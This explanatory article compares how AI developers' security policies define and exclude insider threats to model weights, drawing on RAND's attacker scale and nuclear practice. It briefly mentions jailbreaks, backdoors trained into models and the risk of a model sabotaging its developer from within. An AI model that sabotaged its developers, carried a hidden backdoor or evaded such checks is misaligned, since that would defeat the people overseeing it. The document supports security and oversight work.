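The reviewer should not report to the executives the employee has criticised. In the October dismissals, OpenAI investigated the suspected leak, decided what counted as sensitive and chose the punishment. The three researchers say it never gave them a written explanation. A reviewer appointed by the board could examine the messages and give the employee written reasons without publishing the secrets. If the complaint were about the board, the reviewer would have to come from outside the company.

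## Which insiders do AI labs say they defend against?

Several AI developers publish policies describing the attackers they intend to stop, but these policies differ widely in how they treat the developers' own employees. Some cover them only briefly, and for nine months Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded the employees best placed to steal a model. The policies most often refer to the scale RAND published in 2024, which grades attackers by capability.

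### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND sorts attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches each grade with a security level. A lab at SL3, for example, should be able to stop attackers up to OC3.

| Grade | Typical attackers | Rough resources for one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
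| OC3 | Criminal hacking groups, terrorists and disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | States carrying out routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND asked experts how feasible each of 38 ways of stealing weights was for each grade of attacker, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. It then assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks. Eight methods scored 1 for the first three grades but higher for states, so a lab needs defences against them only at SL4 or SL5.

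The scale combines an attacker's money, skill, staff, equipment and existing access into a single grade. This works fairly well for outsiders, because groups with more money usually have more skill too. It works less well for an engineer who can already copy the weights, because she doesn't need money, helpers or hacking skill and may have none of them.

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and that defending against them deserved significant effort. They disagreed much more about how feasible bribery, extortion and similar methods were. Only two of the 32 people RAND interviewed were specialists in insider threats.

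### Employees in the same grade as criminals

One practical reason to group employees with criminal hackers is that many defences work against both. A hacker who has stolen an engineer's password can do whatever the engineer can, so a limit on who can copy the weights restricts both equally.

But the members of OC3 have little else in common. RAND acknowledges their variety and scores each method according to the member that is best at it. OC3 therefore describes a composite attacker with a criminal group's software, a terrorist's willingness to use force and an employee's access. A lab that could stop this composite would be safe from each of the real attackers, but the grade does not help the lab decide which employees to worry about.

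RAND's scale fits a passive researcher worst. RAND designed it for the theft of weights, so it originally did not cover a researcher who explains a training method to a rival, although RAND's 2026 study extended the levels to such insights. If the researcher instead describes the lab's access controls, the danger depends mostly on who receives the description, since it could help an OC2 hacker or an OC5 intelligence service.

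Each grade includes the capacities of all the grades below it, so an OC4 state has everything a disgruntled employee could offer as well as its own resources. This suggests that an insider backed by a state belongs in the state's grade. An engineer who steals a model for herself is in OC3, but if she steals it for an intelligence service, she is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, even if she copies the same file from the same account.

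A lab at SL3 claims to stop an insider who steals the weights on her own, but not one who has help from an intelligence service. This distinction makes sense if the service gives her something she lacks, such as software that defeats the monitoring. If she can take the weights without help, the lab has not reached SL3.

### Basic and sophisticated insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) divided insiders by their access. Its ASL-3 security standard covered criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. It excluded about ten non-state groups with resources comparable to a state's, and states that specifically target Anthropic, including by compromising an insider.

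A footnote then narrowed the meaning of "internal employees". A basic insider has no access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has such access or can request it. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders, but put sophisticated insiders and those compromised by a state out of scope.

The name "sophisticated" is misleading because it refers to an insider's access, not skill. An infrastructure engineer could count as sophisticated on her first day, and a senior researcher who knows every training method would count as basic if he could not request access to the weights. The distinction also ignores authority, so an executive who could order someone to copy the weights but could not open the system himself would count as basic.

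The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The broader exclusion took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 was the first model it deployed under ASL-3.

Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that could trigger the standard. The first danger was that many people with basic scientific training might use an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets round a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also thought that the few employees able to steal the model added little to the risk. The second danger was that a model able to do a junior researcher's work might sabotage the company from within, which does not require anyone to steal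 the model.

The first argument is reasonable about probability but weaker about harm, because a single employee could give a very large number of people an unguarded model. The LLaMA leak showed that one person can put a model's weights on the internet.

The exclusion also makes ASL-3 weaker than RAND's SL3 against insiders, because SL3 is supposed to stop a disgruntled employee, including one who works with the weights. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the security of frontier AI companies as broadly SL3. Even if that is right about hackers, Anthropic's policy did not claim SL3 protection against insiders.

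### The dispute over cloud companies

Anthropic runs its models partly on machines owned by cloud companies, whose staff may be able to reach the hardware. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams also covered those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The opposing view is that anyone with authorised access is an insider, so a cloud company's staff could count as sophisticated insiders, whom the promise did not cover.

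The wording of version 2.2 favours the post's narrower reading. The footnote is on "internal employees", and a separate clause required Anthropic to document how it would meet the standard on a partner's systems. But the policy did not define "insider", and the broader reading is closer to the IAEA's definition, which includes contractors and vendors. Critics guessed that the narrow reading excluded 50 to 100 people and the broad one 2,000 to 3,000.

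A broad definition of "insider" gives a nuclear plant more people to plan for, such as delivery drivers. It would have given Anthropic fewer if it had counted a cloud company's technicians as insiders. Even the critics thought it unlikely that a large cloud company would risk prosecution to steal a customer's model. Their main complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what it had promised.

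### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it did not design to stop sophisticated insiders. It also plans to collect records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders", whether human or AI.

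The industry recommendation is much stronger and applies once AI can replace a company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. At that point, developers should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the most access would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. The recommendation would cover insiders who misuse internal tools or secretly modify a model, as well as those who steal one.

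In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on version 3.0, thezvi welcomed the inclusion of the chief executive. The praise is deserved, but Anthropic commits to this standard only in some circumstances. If Anthropic is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. That commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

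Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be a good reason to keep developing models, but competition doesn't make it harder for a chief executive to misuse one.

The approval procedure has a related weakness, because a chief executive could approve the assessment of the company's defences against that same executive. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether each risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve the decision if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. Otherwise they hear about it afterwards.

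### Plans after the incidents of 2026

Anthropic updated the security goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap on 19 October 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and the discovery of the recorder at OpenAI. It added the physical security of data centres and the security of the platforms its models run on (Anthropic, 2026). It attributed the additions to its own data-centre construction and did not mention either incident.

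The central records are due by 1 January 2027. They could expose an active insider like Linwei Ding, but probably not a passive one who only talks.

Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from an approved set of weights (*Previous goals*, 2026). While developing it, the company began signing all text passing through its internal systems, which has already caught one rare but harmless fault. Such a check could reveal that an engineer had swapped one model for another, but it would not detect a backdoor that somebody had trained into the approved model.

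Progress on isolated networks has been less steady. In May, Anthropic doubted that they would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built test environments and planned to run some models in isolation soon, but it had not focused on the accompanying physical security.

Some of Anthropic's older plans deal with insiders more directly. In October 2024 it published a non-binding list, which is still on the page where Anthropic (2026) records changes to the policy. The list includes an insider threat programme, authorisation by several people for access to weights, fake weights to attract thieves, and regular sweeps of its premises for surveillance devices like the hidden recorder OpenAI found almost two years later.

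Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give outside evaluators more access in autumn 2026, and these evaluators will be insiders too, like inspectors at a nuclear plant.

### Other developers' policies

In February 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels directly. It recommended SL2 for models that could help with biological or cyber attacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. SL2 does not cover insiders, so the framework recommended protection against them only for the second group of models.

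Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, restricted high-risk models to a core research team and the most dangerous ones to a small number of experts. That leaves fewer people who could steal a model, but those experts are the people Anthropic called sophisticated insiders, and Meta did not set a separate standard for them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 mostly listed controls, such as giving people only the access their jobs require, and did not divide insiders into levels.

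xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 aimed to prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. An employee acting alone is presumably a non-state actor, while one working for a foreign intelligence service may not be.

| Developer and policy | Insiders covered | Insiders excluded | Collusion and coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Employees without access to systems that process weights | Employees with such access; insiders compromised by a state | State pressure excluded; no standard for colluding employees |
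| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026: own plan | Human and AI insiders, through monitoring | None named, but it builds on ASL-3 | No specific commitment |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026: industry recommendation | Everyone, up to the chief executive | None | No separate standard |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Those covered by SL3 or SL4, for models that speed up AI research | Insiders, where SL2 applies | No specific commitment |
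| Meta, February 2025 | No separate category | None named | No specific commitment |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No separate category | None named | No specific commitment |
| xAI, August 2025 | Probably employees acting alone | Probably insiders working for a state | No specific commitment |

Each row describes a policy as of the date given. Developers revise these documents often, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues revised in May 2026, is more ambitious than any of the 2025 policies because it is meant to defend against adversaries at the top of RAND's scale, who can recruit or threaten staff.

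The last column shows the largest difference from nuclear practice, since the IAEA's guidance deals with both collusion and coercion. The closest equivalent in the table is Anthropic's term "state-compromised", which could describe an engineer whose relatives a foreign government had arrested. Anthropic used the term for insiders its standard did not cover. The standard would still have covered an employee who had no access to the weights and was threatened by a criminal.

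### Promises and practice

A published commitment is weak evidence of what a lab does. Anthropic describes its roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of an internal list of security improvements by July 2027. Outsiders cannot see the full list, so they cannot tell whether the unfinished items include the ones that would stop an insider.

Anthropic also plans to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its procedures. The review will not assess whether the results were good, so reviewers could confirm that the company had published a risk report on time without testing whether an engineer could steal the model weights.

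In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had broken its own rules, including by finishing some model evaluations three days late. The disclosure is a good sign about its honesty, but a missed deadline is much easier to notice than a concealed theft.

Better evidence would come from exercises in which testers act as dishonest employees. Anthropic's 2024 plans included simulated insider attacks. Publishing detailed results might show real insiders what worked, but an independent body could examine the results privately and publish only its judgement.

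Anthropic removes some details from the public version of its roadmap so that attackers do not learn too much about its protections. It gives the full version to every full-time employee, which lets staff hold the company to its goals, but any of them could pass the document to an outsider.

A lab may defend against insiders even if its policy barely covers them. OpenAI's 2025 framework did not grade insider threats, but the company has advertised for staff to detect and investigate them.

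### Who describes the threat

In nuclear security, the state describes the adversary and the operator adds local details. AI companies mostly do both themselves. RAND thinks they are right to describe the threat themselves, because they hold information they cannot safely share. But it warns that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond the company.

A company can also exclude an adversary without anyone else taking responsibility for it. When the NRC left aircraft attacks out of the American DBT, it could point to the military and other federal organisations. No government agency took over watching employees with access to the weights when Anthropic excluded them. The FBI might investigate a theft, but only after the weights had been taken.

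Recent rules cover insider threats at AI companies but let each company choose how capable an insider to plan for. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft or modification by internal or external parties. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on companies that sign it to name the adversaries their security should stop, including insiders.

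There are good reasons to leave part of this work to the company, which knows who can copy its weights this month and can change its policy in weeks, whereas a federal rule may take years. But a government knows more about which foreign services are recruiting engineers and how. It also has less reason to choose to defend against an insider whom the company can already stop.

Governments and AI labs could divide the work as governments and nuclear operators do. A government might require every frontier lab to plan for at least one employee who has full access to the model weights and help from a foreign intelligence service. Each lab would then work out which of its staff could fit that description and what they would be able to do.

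Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. The NRC not only reads the arguments of American nuclear plant operators but also stages a mock attack at each plant at least once every three years, based on its own description of the adversary.
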